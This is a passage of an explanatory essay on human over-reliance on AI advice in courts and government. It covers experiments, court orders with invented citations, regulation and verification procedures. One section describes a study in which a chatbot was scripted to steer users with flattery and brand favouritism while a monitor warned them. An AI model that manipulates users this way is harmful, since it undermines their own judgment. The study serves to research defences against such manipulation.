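Judges may be less likely to accept wrong advice than people solving logic puzzles, because they have training, must give reasons, and decide cases where far more than 20 cents is at stake. But a precedent missing from a draft is harder to spot than a wrong price for the ball, which anyone can check by adding two numbers.

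### When the right answer is "I don't know"

A judge can also decide that the evidence does not settle a question and ask for more. Most experiments leave out this option. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) included it in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the language model they used got nearly all of the questions wrong.

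In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask an AI for advice declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

In an experiment, putting money at stake led people with access to AI to decline slightly more questions. They declined 2% without the money and 8% when they gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. People without AI declined 41% under the same incentives. People with AI also rarely declined when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it. With no money at stake, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

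Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants did not know it was wrong, and someone who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to believe one about a film. Participants also could not check the answer during the task, whereas a judge has a record to consult.

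The experiments are relevant to courts because the correct legal response is often to admit that a fact is unknown. Suppose the record does not show whether a tenant could use the stairs while the lift was broken. A judge who notices the gap can ask the parties about it, or rule against whichever side had to prove the point. If a model's analysis assumes the tenant could use the stairs, the judge may never notice that the record does not settle the question.

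### Lawyers, police and jurors

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law or law enforcement in October and November 2022 (*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, 2025). This was just before ChatGPT came out, so the results concern older kinds of algorithm.

In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another crime within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. Kennedy and colleagues randomly attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the respondent. They measured the weight each person gave it with a simple formula:

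weight = (change in the person's estimate) ÷ (distance between the advice and the person's first estimate)

For example, someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 45% has given the advice a weight of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. Someone who moves to 60% has given it a weight of 1.

Most respondents (79%) gave the advice a weight of less than one half, so they trusted themselves more than the adviser. But they gave 6% more weight to the algorithm than to the judge, and 12% more to the judge than to the survey. In the second experiment, a match by facial recognition software made respondents as willing to issue a search warrant as an eyewitness's identification did. In the third, on sentencing, they followed an algorithm's advice about as closely as a judge's, but less closely than a probation officer's or prosecutor's.

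Respondents' stated opinions of algorithms were a poor guide to how much they relied on them. One respondent who wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" had changed their forecasts to match the algorithm's completely, while another who wrote that "Algorithms are good" gave the algorithm's forecasts no weight. A court that asks its judges whether they trust AI may therefore learn little about how much they rely on it.

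Kennedy and colleagues did not test whether people followed wrong advice. Participants received the same advice whether it was attributed to an algorithm or a judge, and giving the algorithm's advice more weight is a mistake only if the algorithm is less accurate than the judge. The experiments show that legal professionals do not reject machine advice out of hand, which is necessary for over-reliance but not evidence of it.

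Jurors may respond differently because they usually have no professional judgment to rely on. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked people in Japan, where lay judges help to decide sentences, to choose between prison and a suspended sentence in a murder case. Participants saw either a judge recommend prison and an AI recommend a suspended sentence, or the reverse. The researchers expected people to side with the judge when the defendant was sympathetic, such as a woman who had killed her violent husband.

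Two experiments, which analysed data from 787 and 860 participants, found no significant effect of who recommended what. Participants did respond to the defendant's circumstances, and were much more lenient towards the woman with the violent husband than towards one who killed her husband because she was fed up with his chronic illness.

Watamura and colleagues interpret this as equal deference to judges and AI, but people who ignored both recommendations would have produced the same result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a group that saw no recommendations or a group in which the judge and the AI agreed. The researchers also excluded about half of the participants for failing questions about the case, so the results describe unusually attentive jurors.

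Very little of this evidence comes from judges. Only 2.8% of respondents in the American survey (about 29 people) had worked as judges, too few for Kennedy and colleagues to analyse separately. None of the other experiments on AI advice recruited sitting judges. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay people by citing earlier research in which professionals and lay people behaved alike. The anchoring experiments, in which even an irrelevant number influenced experienced judges, also suggest that training offers limited protection. But judges practise spotting flaws in legal arguments every day, and that is a different skill from resisting an irrelevant number.

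### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Experiments on public decisions suggest that people may defer to advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

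This test finds automation bias only when people rely more on algorithms than on experts. If they rely too much on both, it will find no bias, even though they are accepting a lot of bad advice. For example, a minister who trusts a chatbot and a senior economist equally would show no automation bias on this test.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. The Netherlands had just had a major scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, and the researchers think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the pattern may also be weaker among officials in general.

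Two other studies suggest that people defer to algorithms selectively. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were more influenced by an algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends how to deploy police. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not increase their trust, which is some evidence against the idea that people accept advice mainly because it comes with reasons. However, a brief explanation from a policing tool is much less persuasive than several pages of legal argument.

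Selective deference is reassuring if officials' intuitions are good, because they will reject advice that conflicts with what they know. It does not protect against mistakes that the official and the tool share. Such mistakes are a particular risk in scenario analysis, because a language model's answer may simply reflect how the official described the situation.

### Court orders with invented authorities

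Real cases can show that wrong AI output reaches official decisions, though it is often unclear who relied on what. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations, inaccurate descriptions of rulings and a case that appears not to exist. Lawyers had pointed out the errors to him, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits the judge with detecting them. That month, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Mississippi replaced an order on a state law about diversity programmes after the state's lawyers questioned its accuracy. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

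In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, both judges said that drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The New Jersey judge said an intern had used ChatGPT, and the Mississippi judge said a law clerk had used the search tool Perplexity. If these accounts are accurate, the intern and the clerk may have trusted the AI too much, but the judges' mistake was issuing their staff's work without proper review. Judges made that mistake long before language models existed, but AI makes it more dangerous because an unchecked draft can now contain entirely fictitious law.

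In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI. The trial judge may not have known that AI was involved, so a warning about AI would have helped only if it had also prompted the judge to check lawyers' citations.

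The Quebec arbitration award that Judge Sheehan annulled in April 2026 comes closest to over-reliance by a decision-maker, since Sheehan objected that the arbitrator could not delegate the decision to a language model. The fictitious authorities show that nobody checked the citations properly, but we cannot tell from them whether the arbitrator would have decided differently without the model.

### Tariffs and an air strike

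The evidence is weaker for executive decisions because governments seldom publish their reasoning. The best-known example is the Trump administration's tariffs of April 2025, which matched a formula that chatbots suggested, though nobody can prove that this was more than a coincidence. An economist and a chatbot could reach such a simple formula separately. If an official did take it from a chatbot, this would be a striking case of over-reliance, because, as Marsh notes, the chatbots had warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried numerous risks. It produced high tariffs on some very poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Drafts or chat logs from before the announcement could show whether the formula came from a chatbot.

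The most serious allegation of over-reliance on AI concerns an air strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February 2026. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. The allegation appears in some reports but remains disputed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Officers can rely too much on software that works as designed, for example by trusting a result based on an outdated record without checking the record's age. To call this automation bias, investigators would need to know what the officers saw, how much time they had, and whether they would have checked the same information more carefully if it had come from a human analyst.

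### What individual cases cannot show about frequency

Even a complete list of bad orders would not show how often people accept wrong AI advice, because courts seldom record when they use AI and nobody knows how many orders involved it. Four failures among 400 such orders would be alarming, while four among 400,000 would suggest that judges and their staff catch nearly every error.

The known cases are also the easiest to detect. The lawyer on the losing side can search for a cited case and find that it doesn't exist, but a precedent missing from a draft or a scenario that an official never considered leaves nothing to look up. Fabricated citations may therefore become rarer as models improve and courts start to check citations automatically, while errors of omission continue unnoticed.

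Researchers could measure how often sitting judges accept wrong AI advice by giving them realistic drafts, some with planted errors, and comparing their decisions with those of judges who worked without AI. The errors would need to include omissions as well as false statements. A judge who looks up every citation would catch an invented precedent, but might still sign a draft that leaves out relevant evidence, such as a neighbour having carried a tenant's shopping upstairs.

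## Whether training, design and rules can limit over-reliance

A court that wants its judges to catch more of the software's wrong advice can train them, change what the software shows them, or make rules about using it. Experiments support some design changes, though few of the participants were judges or lawyers. There is less evidence for training, and many rules only settle who is to blame when something goes wrong.

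### Training and timely warnings

Training should teach people what a tool gets wrong, so that they know what to check. In Pakistan, training led judges to use JudgeGPT far more and shifted them towards safer tasks, but nobody tested whether the trained judges rejected more wrong answers. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. The experience may have taught them to check, or they may have found the citations because they already checked more.

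Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared advance training with warnings. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them at certain points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some learned about these tactics beforehand, while others got a warning from a separate monitoring program when a tactic appeared. Those who got neither followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. Simple warnings cut this to 53.7%, but advance training made no significant difference.

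The experiment had about 30 people in each of five groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefing. It also tested a warning that required a written response. People who got that warning followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not clearly different from the rate with a simple warning or no warning.

The warnings changed participants' behaviour but had no measurable effect on whether they noticed manipulation. Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never flagged one, and the groups reported similar awareness afterwards. A court therefore can't tell whether its training works by asking judges if they feel more alert.

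These warnings would be harder to provide for legal analysis. A program can detect flattery without knowing the right answer, but it would have to find a missing precedent to warn a judge about it. People also get used to repeated warnings, according to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite.

Practice with planted errors might work better than a lecture. Some airport scanners add fake images of weapons to bag scans, then tell screeners whether they missed one. Courts could similarly plant errors in practice files. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that immediate feedback, at least when combined with incentives, helps people reject wrong advice. But nobody seems to have tried this with judges and AI drafts.

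### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for design features that make people stop and think. A common version withholds the AI's answer until users have given their own. This lets users work through the problem without being anchored to the AI's answer, and they can see afterwards whether it changed their minds.

Tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. They also cite a 2026 experiment on psychiatric emergencies, with 373 participants, in which none of three kinds of forcing reduced the influence of biased AI advice about a patient's risk of violence. That task is fairly close to a bail decision. In Agudo and colleagues' mock trials, forming a view first gave people little lasting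 protection. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, notes that people give poorer ratings to designs that make them deliberate, even when those designs reduce over-reliance. A court that chooses software by asking judges which product they prefer may therefore choose one with a higher risk of over-reliance.

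Writing a provisional view first is probably still worthwhile, because it takes a few minutes and leaves a record. If judges did this in a few hundred cases, a court could count how often the AI changed their minds and ask experienced colleagues whether the changes were improvements. Without the record, nobody can tell whether a judge agreed with the tool or merely deferred to it. The Quebec checklist already includes a question about whether judges kept a record of their own analysis.

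### Explanations and links to sources

Explanations often make wrong answers more convincing, although they should help people follow the reasoning and find the flaw. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional language model. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and clickable sources.

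| Feature added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Increased | Increased |
| Clickable sources | Increased, but by less | Decreased |

Both features also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so something else about those three questions may have reduced reliance.

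Explanations may help when they are easy to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A judge can check a model's answer in a minute if it quotes the lease clause that makes the landlord responsible for the lift, but not if it says only that "courts have generally held landlords responsible".

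Links also have limits. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on them, and links don't lead to precedents that the model left out.

A third option is to turn the explanation into a question. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that this helped people spot faulty reasoning better than a plain explanation or no feedback did. This finding is some of the best experimental support for checkpoints like those Dominguez Braswell proposes, although participants judged claims rather than deciding cases.

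### Showing several answers at once

An ordinary chatbot shows one answer, so users can't see how much it might change with another attempt or model. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman repeated Judge Newsom's queries about landscaping and physical restraint using ChainForge, an open-source program that sends one or more versions of a question to several models, as many times as the user wants, and saves the results.

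Google's Bard was the more hesitant of the two chatbots that Newsom asked about the trampoline, and Google replaced it with Gemini about three months before the opinion came out. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked two models, ten times each, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
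| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |

A judge who asked only one of these models, even ten times, would have thought the answer was clear. Both models are now old, so the trampoline result matters less than how easily the program showed that they disagreed.

For the question about physical restraint, Nielsen and colleagues collected 30 answers from three models, totalling almost 2,000 words. Their software gave sentences with similar wording and positions the same colour, so a reader could quickly see that every answer contained much the same definition. Another view faded the repeated text to make differences stand out, such as Gemini usually adding that the person must be restrained against their will.

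Nielsen and colleagues warn that consistent answers are not necessarily correct, and cite evidence that consistently wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs. The view that highlights agreement might therefore increase judges' over-reliance on the models, while the view that highlights differences might reduce it. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated the tools but did not test them on judges, so we don't know whether either effect occurs. There is also little research on advice from several AI systems, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) points out.

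### AI as devil's advocate

A model can also generate arguments against the user's view or its own recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a small language model. For half of them, the assistant gave reasons for its answer when their trust in it was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. When trust was very low or very high, people with this adaptive assistant chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the others. The groups were small, and because the result combines both kinds of help, it does not show how much the counterarguments contributed.

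Counterarguments may also help groups, such as a panel of appeal judges or a cabinet committee. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But junior members described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought the group would reach the same result with less effort without it.

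Asking a language model to play devil's advocate can do harm when the user is right, because the model can write a persuasive case for either side. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, many people became unsure about easy cases after seeing a single wrong rating. It is safer for a judge to ask for a specific fact or hypothetical that would defeat their view than for a persuasive essay against it, because the judge can check the fact or answer the hypothetical and ignore the rhetoric.

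### What checking costs

Every safeguard so far still requires someone to check the output. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this checking often cancels out the benefit of using AI. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy, so the more work they give to AI, the more output they must verify by hand. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and adds that trusting AI more makes its mistakes more harmful.

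Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a legal website, replies that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also objects, fairly, that Yuvaraj has no data on how long these tasks take, but it doesn't provide timings that settle the question either. One reader responded that lawyers can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, and that finding what AI has left out is as burdensome as checking what it has included.

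An invented example shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose a judge needs ten hours to research and write a judgment without AI. The table shows how long the work would take with an AI draft, depending on how thoroughly the judge checks it.

| Task | Without AI | AI draft, full check | AI draft, citations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and reading the law | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
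| Going through the evidence | 3 hours | 3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Writing or editing | 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 10 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |

A judge who does the full check still saves two hours with the tool. Checking only the citations raises the saving to 7.5 hours, and the extra 5.5 hours come from not looking for omissions. A court that reports large time savings from AI drafts should therefore find out what work its judges have stopped doing.

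The best reply to Yuvaraj is that some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A judge who has defined "vehicle" might spend an hour looking for cases that break the definition and never think of a child's toy car. A model can list 20 cases in a minute, and the judge can deal with each in 30 seconds. Whether the toy car breaks the definition doesn't depend on how the model came up with it. If none of the 20 cases breaks the definition, the judge has learned very little, because the twenty-first might. Similarly, a judge can quickly read one contrary precedent that a model has found, but confirming that no others exist takes a full search. AI is therefore more useful for finding problems with a judgment than for confirming that it has none.

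Software can do some of the checking too. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested a model on tax problems that contained contradictory facts. The model ignored the contradiction and answered confidently when asked to solve a problem, but reported it when asked to check the same facts. A court could add such a check with one extra request, though the check would not reveal a fact that nobody had entered.

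*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which a language model suggests a legal argument and a separate program verifies it, much as computers check mathematical proofs. Arguments that fail the check would not reach the user. This could work well for tax thresholds and filing deadlines. But as *Closing the Loop* acknowledges, legal questions often have competing interpretations. A program could prove that a scooter breaks the ban if "vehicle" means any motorised machine, but it could not establish that this is the right interpretation.

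### Rules on how suppliers and agencies test AI

Some rules apply before a judge or official opens the software, so they have a better chance of changing behaviour. The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk any system intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It exempts purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

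The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly and override it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

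These duties could improve the software judges use, but making users aware of over-reliance is a weak goal, because a supplier might try to meet it with a notice that doesn't change their behaviour. A better test would be how often users catch planted errors. The Act also classifies systems by their intended purpose, so it is less clear how it applies to a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using non-compliant systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

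Testing a tool before use can change behaviour, because an agency that finds it unreliable may never give it to staff. But the memorandum would leave out much of the scenario analysis done in government. An official who asks a chatbot for three ways a housing policy might fail could plausibly say that the answer was not a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it almost certainly does not apply to military targeting software like Maven, and it does not bind state governors.

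### Guidance for judges

Guidance for courts mostly reminds judges that they remain responsible. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 permits AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and advises users to verify AI output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, does not recommend AI for legal analysis, or for research that a judge cannot verify independently. It also makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts call for human oversight but are not binding.

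Advice against a particular use of AI, as in England and Quebec, could reduce over-reliance if judges follow it, but no one has published evidence that they do. A general duty to verify is even less likely to change behaviour, because judges already had a duty to get the law right.

New York has gone further by requiring court staff to complete a training course before they use AI on court devices and limiting them to approved tools, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). These rules control access, so they probably change which tools people use.

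In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appellate court, is unconvinced that such rules make reliance appropriate. Williams examined the state's rules, policies and professional guidance on AI in the courts, which require people to understand each tool's limits and review its output carefully. To do that sensibly, people need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reader is to catch them. Williams finds that this evidence does not exist and that institutions use training, checklists and approval procedures instead. For example, New York approves tools for technological safety, not for their suitability to any particular legal task.

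Williams also argues that reviewing the output alone cannot reveal omissions. A rule that requires "careful review" therefore holds judges responsible for omissions they cannot find by reading carefully. A rule requiring an independent search for contrary authority would be more useful, although the search would use up much of the time saved.

### Sanctions and judicial immunity

Penalties could make checking AI output worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because the consequences of not checking are worse for them than the effort of checking. That is plausible but can't be true of all lawyers, since Williams cites a database that lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations. The number does not show whether penalties are failing, because nobody knows how many incidents they prevented.

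Judges face weaker incentives. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a litigant claimed that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to decide his case. The litigant argued that a judge who delegates the whole decision has not performed a judicial act and should lose the usual immunity from lawsuits. The court disagreed because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the lawsuit concerned a case before that judge.

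The court did not find that the judge had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. The court also did not approve of delegating decisions to AI, since judicial immunity covers even malicious rulings and would presumably protect a judge who decided by tossing a coin. The ruling removes the threat of a lawsuit against the judge as a possible deterrent. Litigants can still appeal or seek discipline in the state system, as Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) explains, but both remedies depend on someone noticing the problem.

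A bill introduced in New York's senate in November 2026 would strengthen discipline by making it misconduct for a judge to issue an order that cites non-existent law. The state's judicial conduct commission would consider the judge's culpability and whether the error affected the outcome. The sponsor plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session. It would give judges a good reason to check citations, including those in drafts by clerks and interns. It would not address drafts that omit a real precedent, and judges with limited time might spend it checking citations rather than looking for omissions.

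### A procedure for a judge

The following procedure suits a contested case in a court that allows AI to help with legal reasoning. In Quebec, steps two and three are probably inadvisable. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies in strength.

1. **Write a provisional view.** Before opening the tool, the judge writes down the issue, the likely result and the two or three premises it depends on. In the scooter case, one premise might be that "vehicle" means any motorised machine. *Tested on people other than judges, with mixed results.*
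2. **Ask for the strongest contrary scenarios.** The judge asks for ten cases in which that definition gives an unacceptable result, and answers each one before reading any analysis. The request should not ask who ought to win. *Untested with judges, though small experiments on questions and counterarguments are encouraging.*
3. **Vary the wording.** The judge repeats the question with the facts as the other side would describe them, in a new conversation and preferably with a second model. *Tested on models, whose answers do change, but untested as a way to protect judges.*
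4. **Check the decisive premises.** The judge reads the town's ban, the main precedents and the relevant evidence in the original, then searches separately for authority against the likely result. *Partly tested: links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers to factual questions. The separate search is untested.*
5. **Record what changed.** The judge notes any change from the provisional view and the reason for it, and gives both parties a chance to answer any new point that might affect the result. *Untested.*

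The fifth step is also a check on the others. A judge who can't explain a change of mind without referring to the model's answer should go back to their provisional view and work through the problem again.

### A procedure for an official

An official can follow the same steps but has to check predictions about the world rather than interpretations of a rule. The table applies the steps to the governor's decision about whether to evacuate a town before a flood.

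| Step | What the governor's staff do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a provisional view | Write down the preferred option and the chance that the main bridge stays open, before running any simulation | Tested in other settings, with mixed results |
| Ask for the strongest contrary scenarios | Ask how the evacuation could fail, then ask the police and the bus company what the list has missed | Untested, apart from the example of the stadium simulation |
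| Vary the wording | Leave out the governor's preference, and ask what the evidence shows before asking for advice | Tested on models, but not on officials |
| Check the decisive premises | Ask the county's engineer about the bridge, then run the simulation again with the engineer's estimate | Untested |
| Record what changed | Save the forecasts, the rejected option and the reasons for any change, then compare them with what happened | Untested as a way to limit over-reliance |

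In an emergency, the staff may have time only to write down a provisional view, which takes a minute, and telephone the engineer, which takes ten. The call is probably more valuable, because it brings in information that neither the staff nor the model had.
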